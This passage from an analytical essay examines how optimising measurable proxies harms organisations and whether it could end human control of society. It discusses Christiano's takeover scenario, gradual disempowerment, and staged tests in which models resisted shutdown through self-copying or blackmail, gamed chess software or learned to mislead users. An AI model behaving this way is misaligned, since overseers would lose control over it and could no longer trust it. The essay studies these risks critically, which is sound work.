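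Training people to be sceptical may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases if they wished. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

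In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so automation may not be the whole explanation. But faulty software can mislead more people in an organisation than one bad adviser can, because it can give the same bad advice in every office that uses it.

Reviewers may also approve results they don't trust. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, as GISWatch describes. Staff accepted the software's category in 99.4% of cases. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Overruling a computer takes more time than agreeing with it and may require an explanation. In a summary from the Ford School (2025),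 Ben Green, who studies public algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes a similar point about reviewers with many cases and a tight schedule.

The thousands of individual reviews did not correct the Polish system. Pressure came from outside, when the country's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the software could use.

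### When the measure becomes the aim

A reviewer can compare a system with its goal only while people in the organisation remember the goal. The sociologist Robert Merton explained in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) how officials lose sight of it. A large office needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. They come to value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called the displacement of goals. When an unforeseen case arises, they apply the rules anyway, even if this defeats the rules' purpose.

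His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with the American explorer Richard Byrd in Antarctica. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because serving on an American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence they required.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more personal version of this in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone begins with rich and perhaps unclear values, such as wanting to be healthy or to do good research. An institution or a device offers a simple version, such as a step count or a citation count, and the person gradually adopts it in place of the original. This differs from responding to an incentive. A teacher who drills pupils for a bonus may know that the pupils are learning less, but a teacher who has come to believe that scores are what learning means no longer sees a difference between the two.

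Nguyen draws on *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study how published rankings changed American law schools. In Nguyen's reading, applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, but now they can just aim for the highest-ranked school that will take them.

Goal displacement and value capture are plausible, but they are mainly interpretations. A teacher who has come to value test scores for their own sake may drill pupils in the same way as one who only wants the bonus. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the bonus and see who carried on, or ask people what the measure misses. Capture can also be partial or temporary, as YouTube's later turn from watch time to viewer surveys suggests. Simple scores are also useful because they let thousands of strangers work towards the same goal.

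### Small failures that come to look normal

Staff may keep the goal in mind and still misjudge how close they are to failing it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was hot gas escaping past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none.

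In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers investigated the damage, found reasons to believe that the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with similar or worse damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that doing so had led them to treat a warning sign as an expected result. Her account contradicts the common view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to schedule.

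The shuttle programme's earlier successes made the risk of launching Challenger look smaller than it was. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. Even if every launch had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. The engineers who opposed the launch because of the cold struggled to prove their case, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included flights without damage, and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints colder than 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

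Vaughan's evidence on this one decision is exceptionally detailed. But she chose a case that ended in disaster, and organisations often accept small deviations without one, so her study can't show how often the process leads to an accident. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a close parallel in NASA's acceptance of falling foam, which suggests that Challenger was not a freak event.

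The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described everyday work as moving within three limits: the point where the organisation goes bankrupt, the point where the workload becomes unbearable, and the point where the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overload. Both responses push the work towards the safety limit without anyone having to decide to take more risk.

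Backup protections can hide an organisation's drift towards danger. Suppose a chemical plant has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous fault in 100. All three will miss the same fault only once in a million. If managers drop one check to save money, the remaining two will both miss one fault in 10,000. A plant with 500 such faults a year would then have an accident about every 20 years on average, and would have a 61% chance of going ten years without one. By then, the managers would probably have moved on with good records.

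Rasmussen based the model on inquiries into accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion. It explains them well in hindsight, but it includes no way to measure the distance to the limit, so it is hard to test or use for prediction. He advised making the limit visible to the people doing the work, because cost pressure would otherwise lead them to use up any extra safety margin.

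### The rising cost of going back

Some organisations know that a system is faulty but don't correct it, because too much now depends on it. Suppose a welfare agency replaces its caseworkers with software that does $2 million more harm a year than they did. Going back to caseworkers would cost $3 million in the first year. That cost rises by $3 million every year as former caseworkers find other jobs, suppliers sign longer contracts and other departments connect their records to the software. If the agency looks five years ahead, going back would prevent $10 million of harm. This is worth doing in the third year, when it costs $9 million, but not in the fourth, when it costs $12 million. An agency that finds the fault in the fourth year would therefore keep the software, even though it wouldn't have bought it had it known about the fault.

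The agency would give up even sooner if the harm fell on claimants rather than on its own budget. Fear of losing customers to rivals can also make an organisation more reluctant to correct a system, as it did with Meta over time limits for teenagers.

Switching costs are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they trap people in bad systems. The economist Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that they had kept a better keyboard layout out of use. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence that the rival layout was better was poor. People may stay with an old system because it is good enough.

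Even so, an early correction is usually cheaper, as with OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o.

### What automation gains

Automation can still be worthwhile. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. In a trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy with 685 patients, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a much smaller increase across 17,604 examinations, from 27.3% to 29.5%, mostly from finding tiny growths.

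Some lost skills don't matter. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but this does no harm because calculators are cheap and easy to check against each other. Even a serious loss can be worth accepting. Suppose a clinic's doctors find growths in 28% of patients before they adopt AI and in 34% when using it, but once they rely on it, they find growths in only 22% when it isn't working. The clinic still finds growths in more patients than it did before AI, as long as the AI is working for more than half of the examinations.

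That calculation assumes the doctors know when the AI isn't working. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anybody had tested it independently. Researchers later checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found it had missed two-thirds of the cases. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw one alert at a time. Losing a skill is safest when failures are obvious and something else can take over, so the skills most worth keeping are those people need to judge whether the machine is right.

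### Safeguards and their costs

Braganza recommends using several measures with different weaknesses. This would probably work better if at least one of them did not affect anyone's pay, unlike the extra measures at Wells Fargo. Managers also have to pay for the extra data and decide what to do when the measures conflict. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend tracking doctors' detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI. This is the European endoscopy society's position, based on expert opinion rather than trials.

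A long-run comparison group without the system can reveal slow harm that a short test misses, but the system can affect that group too. In the Polish clinics, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it in the same months. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that the AI was helping. A reliable comparison would need some doctors who never used it.

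Comparison groups also need to be large. By a standard calculation, each group needs about 1,250 examinations to give an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 25%, and about 33,000 to give the same chance of noticing a fall to 29%. A small clinic could not run such a comparison alone. And if the system is good, everyone in the comparison group goes without its benefits.

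Of these safeguards, independent review has the best evidence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much the change in pay mattered by itself. Independent reviewers cost money, and they know less about the work than insiders do.

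A better display might reduce automation bias, which independence doesn't cure. In a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy combined with a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. Doctors who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. But three other language models supplied the ratings, so doctors might come to over-trust the ratings instead.

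A system with an expiry date stops unless somebody makes a case for keeping it, which could help against both habit and rising costs. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that closes state agencies unless legislators renew them, and many other states copied it. Some later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. There is little good evidence that expiry dates lead to better decisions, and a renewal can become as automatic as any other approval. A firm date can also make it harder to hire staff or sign contracts for a system that works well.

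Regular practice without the system keeps a fallback available and reminds staff what the work involves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulators where that was impractical. Yuichi Mori and colleagues propose that clinics might need to work without AI for a period to see how it has affected their doctors, and might withdraw it if the effects are bad. Nobody yet knows how well any of this protects skills. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

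When the system works, switching it off for practice does harm. If AI raised detection by as much as it did in the 685-patient trial, a clinic that switched it off one day in ten would miss adenomas it could have found in about 14 of every 1,000 patients. Practising on a simulator would avoid that harm, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can program a simulator with faults that nobody has thought of.

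## Whether proxy optimisation could end human control

Organisations that could not correct themselves have often needed outside help. Court cases ended Robodebt, and a regulator's cap on growth gave Wells Fargo a reason to repair its controls. Outside help would be harder to find if courts, regulators and newspapers also relied on AI systems that pursued measurable targets. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described how a whole society could lose the ability to steer itself. Christiano assumed that AI would spread through the economy fairly gradually, and that developers would fail at *intent alignment*, building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

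### How patching could stop working

Christiano's story has two parts. Part I, "You get what you measure", can be set out in five steps:

1. Trial and error favours goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.
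2. Machine learning widens the gap. Software can try far more strategies than people can, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves Bob's understanding.
3. People notice the harm and patch the proxies. In one reader's example, a system told to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, so that fewer people fill it in. Officials soon see through this and forbid it.
4. Patching outgrows human judgement. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to find and repair the faults, and they have to judge the repairs by some measure too.
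5. Large reforms meet opposition from the systems already in place, which Christiano describes as "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

A police force might receive few complaints, and the public might feel safe, because the force's software hides failures and intimidates people who complain. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would keep getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI served the public any worse than corporate lobbyists do. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

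The fourth step matters most because people lose control only if society fails to correct its mistakes. In the first three steps, society keeps making mistakes and fixing them, as YouTube did when it optimised for clicks and then for minutes watched. Christiano gives a reason to expect correction to fail, but no example of it failing.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tried to fill this gap with five reasons why a society might not turn back. A company or government that gave up its AI alone might lose out. People who profit from the systems might lobby against limits. The public might be unsure whether anything was wrong, since every published figure would look good. Society might depend on AI as it now depends on electricity, with few people left who could do the work. The systems might also manipulate people or resist being switched off.

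Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, and each had good reason to, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars between tribes. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. This shows that a people can lose control of their future through a series of individually sensible bargains. But the British had their own aims and an army, which makes the parallel closer to the second part of Christiano's story. Clarke also chose cases in which people failed to turn back, and recommends looking for cases in which they succeeded.

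### AI systems that seek influence

The failure in Part II could happen even with a well-chosen measure. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. Some of these might seek influence for its own sake, and would score well because good scores lead developers to give them more influence. If developers then favoured systems that seemed trustworthy, they would also favour those that were good at seeming so. Such systems might behave well until a war or a cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail at once. Military leaders might then find that the systems no longer obeyed their orders.

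In Part I, systems optimise the measures people gave them. In Part II, they pursue something else and treat those measures as tests to pass. A better measure would therefore help with the first problem but might not solve the second.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted the ending of Part II. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the systems might still gain by acting before people took their influence away. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo still doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way.

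Christiano later linked the two parts by describing AI systems seeking power as "the main way the problem is locked in", according to a comment quoting him. On this view, Part I is less of a threat by itself. Bad proxies could lead people to hand over control, but power-seeking systems would be the main reason people couldn't take it back.

### Reasons to doubt the slow version

One argument against the idea that proxy optimisation could end human control is that people often apply a new tool too widely but soon notice and stop. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. Its plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan contained 200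 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to common sense.

Dantzig had advantages that later users of software may lack. The computer only gave advice, the mistake was absurd, and he would have had to follow the diet himself. Many of the Robodebt debts were nearly as absurd, but the people who received them could not stop the scheme. The diet example shows that people can correct obvious errors that affect them, but it is much weaker evidence that they can correct subtle errors that affect others. Part I also concerns a world in which AI does most of the economy's work, which no earlier tool has done.

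Another objection is that the process should already be visible. Companies had used machine learning widely by the end of the 2010s, yet critics of Part I saw little sign of the decline it describes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Clarke cites, thinks social media is an early case, because an algorithm can maximise clicks by making users' views more extreme, which makes them easier to predict. The experiments on YouTube give only limited support for this. Facebook's record is better evidence that software can spread harmful material by optimising a proxy. But Wells Fargo's managers produced millions of unauthorised accounts without any machine learning, so a proxy failure doesn't by itself show that AI is making the problem worse.

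It is also unclear why AI's difficulty with goals that are hard to measure should matter more than its other weaknesses. Machine learning has needed large amounts of data, and economists have only a few hundred figures for a country's national income. Machine learning has also been poor at telling cause from correlation. Either weakness could support an equally gloomy forecast. The best reply is that a system with too little data usually performs badly, which its owner can see, while a system with the wrong measure performs well by the only standard its owner is watching. Developers also have strong reasons to overcome the other weaknesses, because doing so improves their products by the measures they already use.

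### How long a half-controlled society could last

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, objected that the halfway state in Part I would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control.

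Christiano largely accepted that the period might be short. He called Part I misleading on this point because a reader might imagine decades of slow decline. He thought an AI takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, depending mainly on how early things went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. His median forecast was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

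A simple calculation shows why the halfway state might not last. Suppose each new generation of AI widens by 20% the gap between what people want and what they get, and people then use the new AI to close part of it. If they close 25% each time, the gap shrinks by a tenth per generation and is about a third of its original size after ten generations. If they close only 10%, it grows by 8% per generation and more than doubles after ten. The gap stays roughly the same only if the two effects cancel out.

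These numbers are invented, and the share that people would actually close is the main point in dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes online by late 2025, gives a reason for optimism. Society could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those systems were already fairly well aligned, their work would make the next ones even better aligned. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which would undermine Christiano's fourth step.

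This faces two difficulties. First, a commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that somewhat misaligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so their help would be safe only if people could check it. Second, people must want to use the help, because AI that does what its operator wants can't correct an operator who prefers the proxy. In 2020 Facebook already had a way to reduce misinformation, but Zuckerberg would not extend it if that would materially reduce the company's interaction metric.

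### AI as a judge of what people can't count

Tobias Baumann, who works on long-term risks from AI, asked why advanced AI should be limited to easily measured goals. He noted that human organisations have the same weakness, and argued that a general intelligence ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, and he added that overcoming the weakness would, in a sense, require solving alignment.

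Language models can now judge many qualities that software could not measure in 2019. In the feed experiments, for example, models identified posts hostile to the other party. A campaign could ask a model whether a message would help Bob understand the issues, as well as whether it would win his vote. This weakens the first step in Christiano's argument, because developers are no longer restricted to measuring clicks, sales and complaints.

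But the model's judgement becomes a target once developers train other systems to get high scores from it. The model may then fail even if it is almost always right about ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is misleading in a way that scores higher than any honest answer. If a system writes 10 answers and submits the highest-scoring one, the chance that it submits a misleading one is about 1%. If it writes 1,000, the chance is 63%. Checking 100 ordinary answers at random would probably not reveal the problem.

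A second judge could help a great deal if it made different mistakes. If one misleading answer in 1,000 fooled each judge, and their mistakes were independent, only one in a million would fool both. The system that wrote 1,000 answers would then have about a 0.1% chance of finding one that fooled both. But two language models trained on similar text may share many of the same mistakes, and a second judge that shared all of the first judge's mistakes would catch nothing the first one missed.

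The information available to the judge matters as much as its skill. An airline's records can show whether an agent booked a ticket, but no similar record shows whether a new law has made society better.

AI judges therefore weaken the argument most where people can check some of their verdicts against later results. A school could ask a model how well pupils understand a subject, then test a sample of them in a different way a year later. Where nobody can establish the truth even in hindsight, the judge's opinion is likely to become another proxy, though perhaps a much better one than clicks. The feed experiments can't show how accurate such a judge would remain if publishers wrote to please it, because the publishers had no reason to do so.

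### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano begins with what AI systems optimise, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions explicitly, through votes and consumer choices. They also have influence because institutions depend on their cooperation, which they can withdraw. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions that replace people will outcompete those that don't, and both kinds of influence will weaken.

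In the economy, people would lose wages first and then their role in business decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, gives the example of a board that overrules its AI advisers and whose share price then collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Directors would learn not to overrule the AI, even though they would still have the legal authority to do so.

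The closest existing comparison for governments is with states that get most of their revenue from oil. A ruler who can pay for an army from oil sales depends less on the public's cooperation. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and 20% from AI companies. If a quarter of its workers went on strike and paid no tax, it would lose 20% of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 5%. The strikers would have lost most of their power, even though the law on strikes had not changed.

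The argument about culture is less familiar. People copy ideas and habits from one another, and popular ones spread whether or not they do good. Until now, this has been limited because a community whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would decline. That limit would be weaker if machines did the work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and form the relationships through which ideas spread.

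Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one of these areas to cause losses in the others. A company that no longer needs workers might use its profits to lobby against regulation. A government that depends on its taxes would have reason to agree. AI-produced media might persuade voters that the arrangement was natural, which would make them less likely to support a tax on the company. People usually respond to a problem in one area by using their power in another, for example by voting for labour laws when employers treat them badly, but this fails if they are losing power in both.

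The same team published the argument in *Position* (2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper combines history with reasoning about incentives and doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. 80,000 Hours also declines to give a probability and says it feels very uncertain.

### Who would lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed reply. It accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own land, shares and machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition might keep those wages low because AI workers are easy to copy, and governments could tax what they earned. People with money would still be the main consumers of culture, and seeing others harmed by AI content would put people off it.

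On this view, AI might concentrate power among a few people but would not take it from everyone. A few dozen people would run the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would hear about the danger in time, and because there would be so few of them, they could probably agree on a way to avoid it. The notes include a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

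Ownership is a weaker safeguard than it appears. The investors in Christiano's scenario own their companies but don't know what the companies are doing. People's share of wealth could also shrink without any theft. Suppose people own 99% of the world's capital and AI-run organisations with no human owners hold 1%. People spend much of their income, so their capital grows by 3% a year, while the organisations reinvest everything and grow by 8%. The two shares would be equal after about 97 years. But this example also supports the critics, because a yearly tax of 5% on the organisations' capital would stop their share from growing, and governments would have decades to introduce it. The critics also see no competitive reason to let AI systems own capital.

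The critical notes then present the best case for the opposite view, which proved more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and hundreds of others adapt their models. Many users prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who profit from delegating to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, while those who object use AI less and fall behind. No single company could stop this by making its own assistant more truthful, because users could switch to another.

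If 50 people controlled the world's main institutions, humans would still be in control in a narrow sense, but most people would have no practical ability to change or stop the systems that governed them. This affects the choice of remedy, because limiting AI's autonomy would do little to restrain the 50 people giving the orders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that a sociological account of technology has to include people's resistance to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of power but not the strikes, protests and political movements that might slow it down. People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that people cause because they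 expect powerful AI to arrive.

There is good evidence that people resist. Juries found against Meta, most US states then negotiated limits on teenagers' feeds, and hundreds of thousands of comments opposed a change to quarterly reporting. This objection is weaker against Christiano, who expected the public to demand reform but thought the demands would be poorly directed. Resistance also works best while institutions still need the people resisting. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict and reversals, but gives no reason to expect that people would win.

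### A formal argument for a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, try to derive the loss of control from the limits of machine learning. They begin with the assumption that training produces a system that does what its formal objective specifies. In practice it falls short for three reasons:

performance gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

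Approximation error arises because the model can't represent the ideal solution. Estimation error arises because the model learns from limited data. For example, a model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may learn to recognise the leaves instead of the insects. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best version of the model. None of these errors can be negative, so the system meets its objective perfectly only if all three are zero.

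Nobody can write down everything that people want, so even a perfect system would pursue the wrong thing. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't work out in advance which case applies, or where the harm would begin, because they can't express the true goal mathematically.

The last step concerns AI that can plan and act. Such a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal, so strong optimisation would tend to favour systems that resist correction. Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation must be limited, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the models.

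The first part of this argument shows that errors exist, but it also needs them to be large where they matter. A model that misidentifies one insect in a million doesn't meet its objective perfectly, but it may still be safe to use. The step from error to harm has a similar weakness, because nobody has measured how the errors of a deployed assistant are distributed. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case "a plausible default" because the conditions for avoiding it are narrow. But heavy-tailed errors lead to active harm only if they are also related to the goal in the wrong way. Some philosophers cited in the paper dispute that capable systems would inevitably seek resources and resist change.

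If nobody can tell where the harm begins, nobody can tell whether a given limit is low enough to prevent it, or so low that it gives up large benefits for nothing. The cautious stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested gave up a substantial part of the reward, even in small artificial worlds. A developer that accepted such a loss alone would probably fall behind its competitors.

### What has happened and what is still a forecast

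The evidence for the early steps is much better than for the later ones.

| Step | Observed | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error favours measurable goals | YouTube's pursuit of clicks, Facebook's pursuit of comments | That this continues as AI learns to judge quality |
| Machine learning widens the gap | A model trained on simulated ratings learned which users to mislead | That goals people can't measure fall steadily further behind |
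| People patch the proxies | YouTube's viewer surveys, Facebook's lower weight for angry reactions | That patches eventually stop working |
| Patching outgrows human judgement | Reviewers often approve faulty advice from software | That people can't judge repairs even with AI's help |
| Existing systems oppose reform | Managers protected their metrics, and AI models resisted shutdown in staged tests | That AI systems in real use defeat a major reform |
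| Institutions stop needing people | Software makes or prepares some decisions that officials used to make | That governments and companies can ignore the public |

People are already delegating decisions as well as tasks. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse act through their users' accounts. Polish job centres almost always accepted their software's recommendation, though it was far simpler than today's AI. Neither example shows that people have lost control, because a user can disconnect an agent and Poland eventually gave up its system. Better evidence would be an organisation that tried to withdraw an AI system it knew to be harmful but couldn't.

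The staged tests are a reason to take the fifth step seriously. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In another they cite, models playing chess against a strong program often exploited flaws in the software to win. The chess result illustrates the proxy failure in Part I, since the models registered a win without playing better chess. The shutdown results are closer to Part II. These tests show what models can do in situations that researchers designed, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

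### Remedies for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence before trying to protect it. For the economy, governments could track labour's share of national income and estimate AI's share separately. They would need other measures for culture and politics, such as how much of what people read is written by AI and how far officials depend on it to write and interpret laws. A falling labour share could be an early warning, but it can also have other causes, and it wouldn't show whether owners still controlled their companies.

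These indicators could themselves become targets. If a law required people to make a certain share of decisions, an organisation could comply by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommended. A more useful indicator might be how often people overrule the software and whether their decisions then take effect. But this would also stop working if anyone gained from raising it, because reviewers could reach any required number by overruling the software in cases that didn't matter.

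In its summary, 80,000 Hours divides the remaining proposals into three groups. The first would restrict AI's influence through compulsory human oversight, higher taxes on income from AI, and social norms that value human choice. The second would strengthen people's influence through better democratic procedures, systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent their interests. The third is research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems in line with human values, as well as each system separately. This is called "ecosystem alignment", and it is still more a research question than a plan.

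Taxing AI income is the most developed of these ideas, because governments already know how to tax companies. It could replace lost wages and slow the growth of organisations that people don't control. But it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies for revenue, which is one of the changes Kulveit and colleagues fear. Paying some of the money directly to citizens as a legal right would give them income that a minister couldn't easily withhold, though a parliament could still repeal the law.

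AI delegates could help people who don't have time to follow every decision that affects them. A delegate might read a proposed law and warn a tenant that it would raise their rent. But if its developer trained it on users' approval, it might tell the tenant what they wanted to hear. The delegate would need to be tested in a way that doesn't depend on the tenant's opinion, such as by checking whether it gives the same account of the law to people on opposite sides.

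*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to restrictions that would keep people in charge even after strong evidence that AI is well aligned. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a government that rejected better decisions by AI could do serious harm. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban on delegation, but it is weaker against rules that let people take back decisions they have delegated. A society could then use AI's advice and still change its mind if the evidence of alignment turned out to be wrong.

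The same notes suggest leaving much of the work until later, because if the problem is gradual, people would have time to understand it and better AI to help them solve it. Waiting is sensible for detailed rules about an economy that doesn't yet exist, but riskier for safeguards that depend on people's present bargaining power, such as a right to income from AI or independent access to the systems that governments use. Christiano also estimates perhaps a year between losing control and a takeover, which would leave little time to write new laws.

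Clarke recommends preparing institutions to respond to early warnings, and publishing in advance what those warnings would look like. This may not work if harm comes so slowly that people ignore it, as many did with climate change, or so fast that the first clear warning comes too late. A government could commit to suspending a system if specified failures occurred, and rehearse doing so while the service still has the staff and records it needs to run without the system.
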